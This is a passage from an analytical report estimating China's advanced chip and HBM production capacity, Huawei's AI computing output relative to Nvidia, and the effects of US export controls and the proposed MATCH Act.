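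The gap is wider than it looks, because Nikkei's lower figure covers all of China while the higher one covers only SMIC. The two figures may also use different units. SMIC states its total capacity in 200 mm wafers and counts each 300 mm wafer as 2.25 of them, so 20,000 of the larger wafers become exactly 45,000. This may be a coincidence, as nothing in the SemiAnalysis article suggests that it counted in 200 mm wafers.

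### From wafers to working AI dies

Suppose that China makes 20,000 advanced wafers a month and uses all of them for AI processors. Huawei doesn't publish the size of its Ascend dies, so assume 8 cm², the size of the largest AI dies. About 65 fit on a wafer. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report of a yield of roughly 20% for the largest dies that SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips. The calculation is then:

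- 20,000 wafers × 12 months = 240,000 wafers a year
- 240,000 wafers × 65 dies = 15.6 million dies
- 15.6 million dies × 20% = 3.1 million working dies

Doubling the yield to 40% would double the number of working dies to 6.2 million without any additional machines. The next table shows the same calculation for the other capacity figures.

| Wafers a month | Working dies a year at 20% yield | At 40% yield |
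|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.1 million | 6.2 million |
| 45,000 | 7.0 million | 14.0 million |
| 60,000 | 9.4 million | 18.7 million |
| 100,000 | 15.6 million | 31.2 million |

These figures count dies rather than finished chips. A processor such as the Ascend 910C needs two dies as well as high-bandwidth memory, which may run out first. Even with a perfect yield, 20,000 wafers a month would produce only 1.3 million dies of this size, so the SemiAnalysis article is mistaken in stating that they could produce millions of Ascend dies every month, though millions a year is plausible.

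Yield is harder to estimate than capacity. SemiAnalysis has put the defect density of SMIC's 7 nm process near 0.14, about double that of TSMC's N5 and N6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. If the unit is defects per square centimetre, as is usual, Murphy's model gives a yield of 36% for an 8 cm² die at SMIC and 59% at TSMC. The Bloomberg figure of 20% would require about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. The two estimates may be compatible, because the model counts only defects, and a chip can also fail by running too slowly or needing too much voltage.

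Die size affects yield so much that companies have a strong reason to split large processors into smaller dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 4 cm², and 84 of them work if there are 0.14 defects per square centimetre. Those 84 dies can be joined in pairs to make 42 processors, compared with 24 from a wafer of 8 cm² dies. Packaging losses and the space taken up by links between the two halves reduce the gain, but it is still large.

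Small dies also explain why SMIC uses so much of its capacity for phone chips. At 0.24 defects per square centimetre, a wafer would produce about 320 working chips the size of the Kirin 9030 but only 13 large AI dies. Patel and colleagues found that phone processors made better business sense for SMIC in 2025.

#### Which capacity estimate fits the shortage

Production targets offer a rough check on capacity estimates. Huawei reportedly aims to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR processors in 2026, and Cambricon aims to deliver 500,000 AI chips. If every Huawei processor needs two large dies and every Cambricon chip needs one, the two companies would need 2 million working dies, or about 13,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield.

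If China makes fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month, these two companies would take most of them, which fits the shortage described in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). If SMIC makes 60,000, more than 45,000 would be left over. Phones would not easily use them up, since 10,000 wafers a month would be enough for nearly 40 million phone chips a year. The lower figure therefore seems closer to actual output in early 2026, unless yields are much worse than 20%. That figure may already be out of date, given how fast SMIC is expanding.

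Huawei's sales of Ascend processors are a poor measure of how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make, because TSMC, in Taiwan, made some of the dies. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls. That is almost as many as 20,000 wafers a month would yield in a year if 20% of the dies worked.

### Fabs beyond SMIC

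Estimates that cover only SMIC will become less useful as other companies start making advanced chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei and its partners spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making them the world's fourth-largest buyer. That annual spending is roughly enough to equip one of the cheaper new fabs. According to Nikkei's sources, PengXinWei runs pilot lines for Huawei's chip development, and Dongguan Guangmao Technologies plans to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Both companies are in southern China and linked to Huawei.

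SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on government orders, according to STEEL Team and colleagues. A licence can save a fab years of development, though the fab still has to get good yields on its own machines. Licensing also weakens any control that names only SMIC.

Nikkei's sources describe an official target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years, and some mention a further 500,000 by 2030. TSMC expects its 2 nm lines alone to reach 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). Each TSMC 2 nm wafer would carry far more transistors than a wafer from SMIC.

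### What the installed immersion machines permit

No public source gives a reliable count of the immersion DUV machines in Chinese fabs. The head of ASML's China business told TMTPost (2023) that the country had almost 1,400 ASML machines, but that figure includes older kinds that can't make 7 nm chips. A claim that ASML would install 600 DUV machines in China by 2025 was a mistranslation. ASML told Tom's Hardware that 600 was its target for yearly production worldwide (*ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*, 2023).

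The number of immersion machines that the capacity estimates would require depends on how many exposures each wafer needs and how fast the machines run. SMIC's 7 nm process uses about 19 masks for multiple patterning up to the second layer of wiring, compared with about 10 for a TSMC process with EUV. As a rough calculation, if a whole wafer needs 40 immersion exposures and each machine averages half of its rated 330 wafers an hour because of maintenance and delays, one machine can handle about 3,000 finished wafers a month.

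| Advanced wafers a month | Immersion machines needed |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 7 |
| 60,000 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 34 |
| 600,000 | about 200 |

China almost certainly has enough immersion machines for any of the current estimates, so counting them doesn't help determine which estimate is right. The extra 500,000 wafers a month in the 2030 target would require about 170 more machines, which is more than ASML expects to ship to all its customers in 2026. Memory makers and 28 nm fabs also compete for these machines. A ban on new immersion machines would do little to stop China from reaching 100,000 wafers a month, as long as the existing ones keep running, but it could prevent China from meeting the 2030 target.

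Patel and colleagues consider even ASML's NXT:1980 series, immersion machines that date from the mid-2010s, fully capable of making 7 nm-class chips. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to ASML machines that fabs had stockpiled before the restrictions. Stockpiling is only part of the explanation, because, as Fedasiuk and Torres pointed out, it was still legal to sell immersion machines to most Chinese buyers in July 2026.

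#### Where immersion DUV stops

Cost will probably limit how fine a pattern immersion DUV can print before physics does. SemiAnalysis considers quadruple patterning the economic limit, and calculates that it would be enough for the finest wires in TSMC's 5 nm process, which repeat every 28 nm.

STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that a hypothetical N+4 process at SMIC would reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, but two more wiring layers would probably need quadruple patterning. An N+5 could reach 163.6 million if SMIC moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which would require new wafer-thinning and alignment steps. These figures describe what is possible, not SMIC's plans. The extra exposures would also reduce output and yield, so China could reach a finer node but make fewer chips.

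Huawei stacks circuits on top of each other using a method it calls LogicFolding. It splits a block of logic between two dies and bonds them face to face, which shortens the wires and allows higher speeds. Huawei announced the method for its 2026 phone processor in a paper that Deng (2026) covered in *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*. A teardown of the finished chip followed in the autumn, according to Bùi in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*.

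Stacking makes density figures overstate how advanced the manufacturing process is. Huawei's plans lead to 295 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031, but that figure includes every layer in the stack. Counted the same way, AMD's MI450X would already have 460 million in 2026. A stacked chip also uses more silicon, so stacking can improve each processor without increasing the number of transistors a fab makes per wafer.

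### Chinese lithography machines

Chinese immersion machines would matter most if ASML stopped selling or servicing its own. Shanghai Aishengna, which began producing immersion machines in 2026, took in engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei, according to The Straits Times. SMIC has tested a Yuliangsheng machine since September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* reports that some critical parts still come from Japan and that delays at Chinese suppliers have held back production.

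If Aishengna's first five machines were as fast and precise as ASML's, they could handle about 15,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the calculation above. Nobody has published the speed of Aishengna's machines or how accurately they line up one exposure with the next. Tom's Hardware reports that they can reach 7 nm through multiple patterning, but a source told Reuters that they are still far from matching ASML's.

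A fab with a Chinese lithography machine would still depend on foreign suppliers. Chinese companies sell less than 1% of the photoresist for immersion lithography, and the best Chinese machines for coating and developing it have reached only the 28 nm class. A leading Chinese laser maker has a prototype designed for 90 and 65 nm machines.

Earlier announcements are a reason for caution about the 2026 reports. SMEE built a prototype DUV machine in 2011 that never achieved steady sales. In 2023, one of its shareholders claimed that SMEE had developed a 28 nm machine, then withdrew the claim. The 2026 reports are more credible because they include deliveries to fabs, but they still depend on unnamed sources.

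AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published the month before those reports, uses ASML's history to predict China's progress. It puts the arrival of a commercially viable Chinese immersion machine for 7 nm between 2032 and 2038, most likely around 2035. The July news is consistent with this forecast, since five machines in testing are not a commercial product. But a state-backed fab could use a slow and unreliable machine years before a private company would buy one, so Chinese machines may start adding to the country's output earlier than the forecast dates.

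Chinese-made EUV machines are further away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype, and Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that the country was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The prototype had not made any working chips by August 2026. Published dates for the next steps differ widely, partly because they refer to different achievements.

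| Source of the date | Achievement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People who spoke to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Report on Langdao Silex's light source | Mass production | 2029–2031 |
| AI Futures Project | EUV machines on a commercial scale | Late 2030s |

Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed an EUV light source in October 2026. It produces 15 watts, and the company claims that 90% of it is Chinese (Li, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026). ASML needed about 250 watts to expose 125 wafers an hour on its early production machines. With the same optics and photoresist, a 15-watt source would expose seven or eight an hour. A production source must also run steadily for months. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026), Jo also cautions against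 reading too much into such announcements.

Huawei's plans suggest that it doesn't expect EUV soon. It aims to reach its density targets up to 2030 by stacking circuits. STEEL Team and colleagues list EUV as a possible explanation only for the 2031 target, because the jump in density that year is so large. Even if a Chinese EUV machine made working chips in 2028 or 2030, it would add little to the supply of AI chips until it could process thousands of wafers a month.

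## Memory supply and estimates of total AI computing power

To make an AI chip, a packaging plant must combine working logic dies with memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, gives approximate die sizes for Huawei's recent chips, which allow a comparison of logic and memory supply. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, has two logic dies of about 4 cm² each. At the defect rates in the previous section, one wafer provides enough dies for about 30 to 42 of these chips. Making a million of them a year would therefore take only 2,000–2,800 wafers a month, while the lowest estimate of China's advanced output is just under 20,000 wafers a month.

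The version of the chip with HBM also needs four HBM stacks, so a million chips would need four million. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about two million stacks in all of 2026.

China's requests to the United States also suggest that memory is the tighter limit. According to Patel and colleagues, China asked Washington to relax the HBM controls in the 2025 trade talks but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC. In September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50% as memory costs rose, according to Reuters, cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026).

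HBM clearly limits Huawei's AI chip production, but rivals such as Cambricon may be short of logic dies as well as HBM, because they have low yields and little capacity at SMIC.

### How equipment controls reach memory makers

HBM starts as ordinary DRAM wafers. The manufacturer then etches thousands of vertical holes through each die, fills them with metal to carry signals between layers, grinds the wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimetre and bonds the dies into a stack. Patel and colleagues put CXMT's capacity at a little over 250,000 DRAM wafers a month in September 2025, and calculated that China could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half its wafer capacity. But CXMT lacked the equipment to convert its production lines to HBM. Controls on a few types of machine can therefore limit HBM production even while DRAM production grows.

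Epoch AI lists which machines the controls cover. It compiled the list with Huawei's plan to stack logic dies in mind, but making HBM requires most of the same steps.

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's machines only |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
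| Cutting, aligning and temporary bonding | DISCO, SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Inspecting the bonds | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

CXMT had several ways around the restrictions. It expected BIS to add it to the Entity List in 2024 and stockpiled years' worth of tools, but BIS did not list it. Patel and colleagues report that it could still buy leading equipment for the vertical connections from Japanese suppliers. The most advanced machines for bonding HBM3 stacks are restricted, but older ones can bond them more slowly at little extra cost. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity for drilling and stacking, so restricting only CXMT would leave part of the work uncontrolled.

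### The stock of imported HBM

Most Chinese AI chips so far have used foreign memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. An Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

Samsung shipped seven million high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks in the month between the announcement of the HBM control in December 2024 and the deadline for full compliance. Before packaging losses, that gave Huawei enough memory for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than all the Ascend chips it shipped in 2025.

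The figure of 1.6 million is a ceiling, because other companies took some of the stacks and packaging ruined others. Epoch AI estimates how much Huawei had left at the start of 2026. Its calculation, converted here from gigabytes into stacks, runs as follows:

- Huawei's 80% share of 13 million stacks is 10.4 million.
- By then Huawei had made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, with eight. If 80% of packages work, they used 7.6 million stacks.
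- The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 working 910Cs.

Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips to its 2026 estimate because smuggled memory probably replaced some of the stock during 2025. This brings the estimate to 430,000 chips, after which the stock runs out. Patel and colleagues had expected it to run out by the end of 2025.

### Chinese HBM in late 2026

CXMT, now a large DRAM maker, had 9% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and its own revenue had risen more than sevenfold (Chen, 2026, *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*). But the three foreign suppliers of HBM still had practically all the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter.

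The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory used in many current AI chips. Popa adds that only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E output works, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and that as of late October, CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. One of the Reuters sources said that in tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, and that it would probably cost more than comparable foreign memory. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could follow in 2027.

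Stacking magnifies small weaknesses, because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If all the losses came from stacking eight dies, a 70% yield would mean that each layer succeeds about 96% of the time, and a 25% yield would mean about 84%. CXMT also has a commercial reason not to hurry into HBM, since ordinary memory is selling at record prices and a wafer of it produces far more sellable output than a wafer of HBM. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, attributes the decision to start production anyway to China's memory shortage, and notes that CXMT faces limits on importing critical equipment.

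The Ascend 950 is Huawei's first AI chip with memory the company designed itself, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), but Huawei has published few details of how the memory is made. Downing (2026) reported in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* on 25 November that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source, and that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume.

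Epoch AI infers some details of the memory supply from Huawei's 950 chips, which come in two versions with the same logic dies. In a purported photograph of the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM, so it is probably closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory used in phones. Huawei lists the other version, the 950DT, with either 144 or 96 gigabytes. The 96-gigabyte model runs at full bandwidth, which fits four stacks of eight dies each rather than twelve. Disabling one of the 144-gigabyte model's four stacks would leave 108 gigabytes and reduce the bandwidth. CXMT is more likely to be able to make eight-die stacks in quantity.

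### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. It then converts the total into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's arithmetic speed with that of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an Ascend 950 about 1,000 trillion, so a 950 counts as roughly 0.51 H100-equivalents. The 910C doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic of this kind, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. The last column below is calculated from these ratings, with the 910C making up the rest of the published total.

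| Chip | Source of memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | LPDDR or similar, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Imported stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. By these estimates, Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with less than 4% of the computing power. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, the computing power figure is 6%.

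About 43% of Huawei's total in the table depends on foreign HBM. Another 43% comes from the 950PR, whose slower memory makes it useful for only part of the work of running a language model. The model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads. It then generates the answer piece by piece, reading its parameters from memory again for each piece. The 950PR suits the first stage, and Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which suits the second.

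The inputs vary greatly in quality. Huawei's target of 750,000 950PRs comes from a press report. Epoch AI estimates smuggling from the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory. It assumes that all revenue above their usual level came from illicit HBM sold at $15 a gigabyte, and it calls the result highly speculative. Epoch AI's total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. The match supports the number of chips but not the division between types of memory, and the reported figure is Huawei's expectation rather than a count of finished chips.

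Later news casts doubt on the input for Chinese HBM. If Downing is right that nobody in China was making HBM in volume by late November, the figure of 240,000 chips may be too high. Removing all of them would cut Huawei's estimated computing power by 14%.

The conclusion would also hold if Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM were too low. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each year's HBM wafer rate only at the end of that year, and that finishing a chip takes five months from starting the wafer. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate by three-quarters. Without them, Huawei could make about 960,000 950DTs from Chinese HBM, which would raise its output to a little over 5% of Nvidia's.

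#### From 2027 to 2030

For later years, Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, without stockpiles, smuggling or slower memory. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecasts of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM and assigns Huawei a declining share, because it expects Cambricon, Alibaba and others to want more. It adds another 10% for production by XMC, all of which it assigns to Huawei. For comparison, it assumes that Nvidia will use 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028.

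| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers a month for HBM, at year's end | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 65% |
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The last row is the product of the two above it. Huawei's output rises to about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, but Nvidia's approaches 100 million, so Huawei's stays near 1% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia produces more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei. Huawei's output is higher relative to Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, at 1.4% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

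These percentages understate what China could produce by itself because they leave out chips like the 950PR. If CXMT supplies the memory for all 750,000 of them, Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese memory is about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's.

By 2028 the bigger change is in the chips. SMIC's N+3 process fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep about the same lead until 2030. Huawei wants to double performance with each generation, and will have to get most of the gain from larger dies and more dies per package, both of which lower yield. Its first Ascend chip with stacked logic is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first is expected.

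Transistor density explains only part of the ninefold difference in computing power per gigabyte. Chip design, packaging, power supply and the amount of memory each company chooses to attach also matter. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes for Nvidia's main chip in 2028, but reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. Huawei could also attach less memory to each chip, but it would then need more logic dies for the same amount of HBM, and SMIC's output could become the limit.

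Epoch AI also tested two extreme cases. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's that year. If China instead increased its HBM wafer output 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be large by today's standards, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

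### More optimistic forecasts

Forecasts that sound much more favourable to China than Epoch AI's often agree with it about the number of chips. TrendForce expects shipments of advanced Chinese AI processors to grow by more than 83% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei, 800,000 chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026, imply growth of 88%. TrendForce's forecast sounds more favourable because it compares China's shipments with those of earlier years, while Epoch AI compares China with Nvidia.

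Patel and colleagues were far more pessimistic in 2025, forecasting only 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs for 2026 without more foreign HBM. Their forecast for CXMT's HBM was at least as high as Epoch AI's. The forecasts differ mainly because Huawei turned to slower memory for half its chips and because Epoch AI expects some of the imported stock to last into 2026. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models.

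Cambricon's target of 500,000 chips for 2026 is harder to reconcile with the memory supply. The company shipped about 116,000 in 2025, so it would have to more than quadruple its output while HBM was scarce and its yields were low. Its third-quarter sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened. If it met the target and each chip were as fast as an Ascend 950, it would add computing power equal to about 1% of Nvidia's output.

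Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan told clients that the "effective gap" was narrowing, The Straits Times reports. His argument is about whole systems. A good network keeps chips from waiting for data, and Huawei plans to link up to 8,192 chips in one fast network, whereas Nvidia links 72. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei competes best on whole systems, but notes that distant chips have to communicate over crowded, shared links, and that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge the system.

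Better networks and software can only help customers use more of the computing power their chips already have. If Nvidia's customers typically got 40% of their chips' maximum speed and Huawei's got 100%, the best possible result, Huawei would gain a factor of 2.5 relative to Nvidia, far less than Nvidia's lead of about 26 times in 2026. Huawei's software probably widens the gap currently. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's.

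### A large share of a small market

Chinese companies can dominate their home market without making many chips, because their share also depends on how many foreign chips enter the country. The 2025 column below uses unit figures from Tom's Hardware and counts all the small unnamed suppliers as Chinese. The 2026 column applies TrendForce's forecasts of 83% growth and a 90% domestic share.

| AI chips supplied to China, millions | 2025 | 2026 |
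|---|---|---|
| Chinese makers | 1.64 | 3.0 |
| Nvidia and AMD | 2.36 | 0.33 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Chinese share | 41% | 90% |

The Chinese share of the market more than doubles, while the total falls by a sixth. Chinese makers would have to grow by about 120% to keep the market at four million chips.

Other forecasts give a lower share. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that in June TrendForce expected domestic suppliers to take 56% of China's AI server market in 2026 and chips designed by Chinese internet companies to take another 23%. With the same growth, a combined share of 79% would give a total of 3.8 million, still slightly below the 2025 total. These figures are not fully consistent, since the foreign share in 2025 is 34% in the June forecast and 59% in the unit figures.

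Chip counts also don't reflect differences in speed. Many of the Nvidia chips sold to China in 2025 were probably H20s, a version with much less arithmetic power that Nvidia made to satisfy export rules. Total computing power may therefore have fallen less than the number of chips, or not at all. But demand was growing fast, and Huawei could not keep up. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, and DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them, half of what Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make in 2026.

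### Computing power made, installed and used

Epoch AI's estimate covers only Huawei's production. Epoch AI assumes elsewhere that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce, which would put total Chinese production at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Chinese companies can install more than that by importing chips, and use still more by renting chips in other countries.

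| Quantity | What it includes | US controls that limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China | Chips from Chinese fabs | Equipment and HBM |
| Installed in China | Chips made there and not exported, plus legal and smuggled imports | Equipment, HBM and chips |
| Used by Chinese companies | Chips they use in China, plus chips they own or rent abroad | All of these, plus controls on remote access |

Even the first quantity is less clear than it looks, because much of Huawei's 2025 output consisted of TSMC logic dies and Korean HBM packaged in China.

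China's chip imports depend on both US and Chinese policy. From January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Federal Register text limits shipments of a product to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so 900,000 of them would have added more computing power than Huawei's entire production for the year. Yet Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026. The Chinese government was pressing companies to buy domestic chips, so US controls were not the only cause of the missing imports.

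Chinese companies avoided both obstacles by renting chips abroad. Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented Nvidia's Blackwell chips from providers such as Oracle and Google, and trained its Seed models in the United States. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance have also trained their newest models in South-East Asia (cited in 황, 2026, *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist, writes that Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market (2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*).

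Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent advanced US chips from a data centre operator in Malaysia without a licence, although it needed one to obtain the same chips for its own data centre there, as guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed in May. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

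The rule that took effect on 19 November narrows this exception. Suppliers of advanced AI chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. An H100 scores 15,832, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. It is about 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s, or three of its standard racks. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster on paper.

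The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to order advanced chips from foreign fabs such as TSMC's.

The new control on data centres doesn't cover HBM or remove chips already running abroad. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The effect on the computing power that Chinese companies use will therefore depend on how many licences BIS grants and how much operators value their future supply of US chips.

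### How much of the shortfall equipment controls explain

Huawei would probably have trailed Nvidia even without the controls, so Nvidia's lead doesn't measure their effect. Patel and colleagues come closest to estimating that effect directly. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than five million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every available logic die.

That number depends on their high estimate of SMIC's capacity. At SemiAnalysis's defect rate, five million 910Cs, which have large dies, would take about 24,500 wafers a month, more than Nikkei's sources thought all of China was making. The same number of Ascend 950s, which have smaller dies, would take about 10,000, which is just possible if the remaining wafers go into phones and other designers get very little. Five million 950s would equal 2.5 million H100s, or 11% of Nvidia's 2026 output instead of just under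 4%. So the memory shortage may have cut Huawei's computing power by as much as two-thirds.

Most of that loss probably comes from the control on HBM sales rather than controls on equipment. Samsung was willing to sell Huawei's suppliers millions of stacks a month, and stopped direct sales when the law required it. If the United States had restricted only equipment, Huawei could have kept buying Korean memory.

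Equipment controls prolong that shortage by slowing CXMT. It is unclear by how much, because CXMT is also new to HBM, which SK Hynix has made for more than a decade. If unrestricted tools had raised CXMT's yield from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, Chinese HBM would have supported about 670,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026 instead of 240,000. The additional chips would equal about 1% of Nvidia's output. Better access to tools might also have let CXMT convert more of its DRAM lines, but its large stockpile suggests that a lack of machines was not its only problem.

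Equipment controls have a clearer effect on the logic dies. Without EUV, SMIC's transistor density is half that of the TSMC process Nvidia is moving to. If SMIC could match that process, Huawei could at most roughly double its computing power with the same number of chips, to about 8% of Nvidia's. This is an upper limit on the effect of the controls, because Samsung and Intel have struggled to keep up with TSMC even with EUV machines. A different control, the foreign direct product rule, cut off Huawei's access to TSMC.

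No simple split among the controls can account for the number of wafers. While high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer than logic dies, more machines at SMIC would not give Huawei more AI chips, so the equipment controls seem to have no effect on volume. If HBM became plentiful, the same machines might add millions of chips. The effect of each control therefore depends on which others are in force, and adding up separate estimates would count some of the shortfall twice or not at all.

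In the short run, controls on chips affect the computing power installed in China more than controls on equipment do. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Nvidia had 66% of the Chinese market in 2024. Nvidia can supply chips much faster than a Chinese chipmaker can learn to make them.

Equipment controls should become more important as Chinese HBM production grows. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead into two parts, using logarithms so that they add up. The shortage of usable HBM accounts for 81% of the lead in 2026 and 52% in 2028. The rest is computing power per gigabyte, which better lithography would improve. The forecast depends on CXMT increasing its HBM production from 30,000 to 100,000 wafers a month in two years, which would require more machines to etch and fill the holes that connect the stacked memory chips.

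## Expert testimony and the dispute over tighter controls

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, may soon determine whether CXMT can buy those machines. As first drafted, it would bar sales of all immersion DUV machines to China and stop foreign engineers from servicing the ones already there. Nobody has tried either measure on a national scale, so the debate rests mostly on the judgement of people who know the machines or the rules. Many of them have something at stake. Toolmakers want to keep their customers, the Dutch government wants to protect its leading technology company, and some of the bill's supporters worked on the controls it would extend.

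### What the MATCH Act would change

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. The April text covers all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". (Overlay is how accurately a machine lines up one exposure with the last.) It also covers the tools that etch and fill the vertical connections in stacked memory. CXMT needs these tools to make more HBM.

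Stricter rules apply to "covered facilities", which include Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips and all sites belonging to Huawei, Hua Hong or Chinese toolmakers. These facilities could receive almost nothing that contains US parts or depends on US technology.

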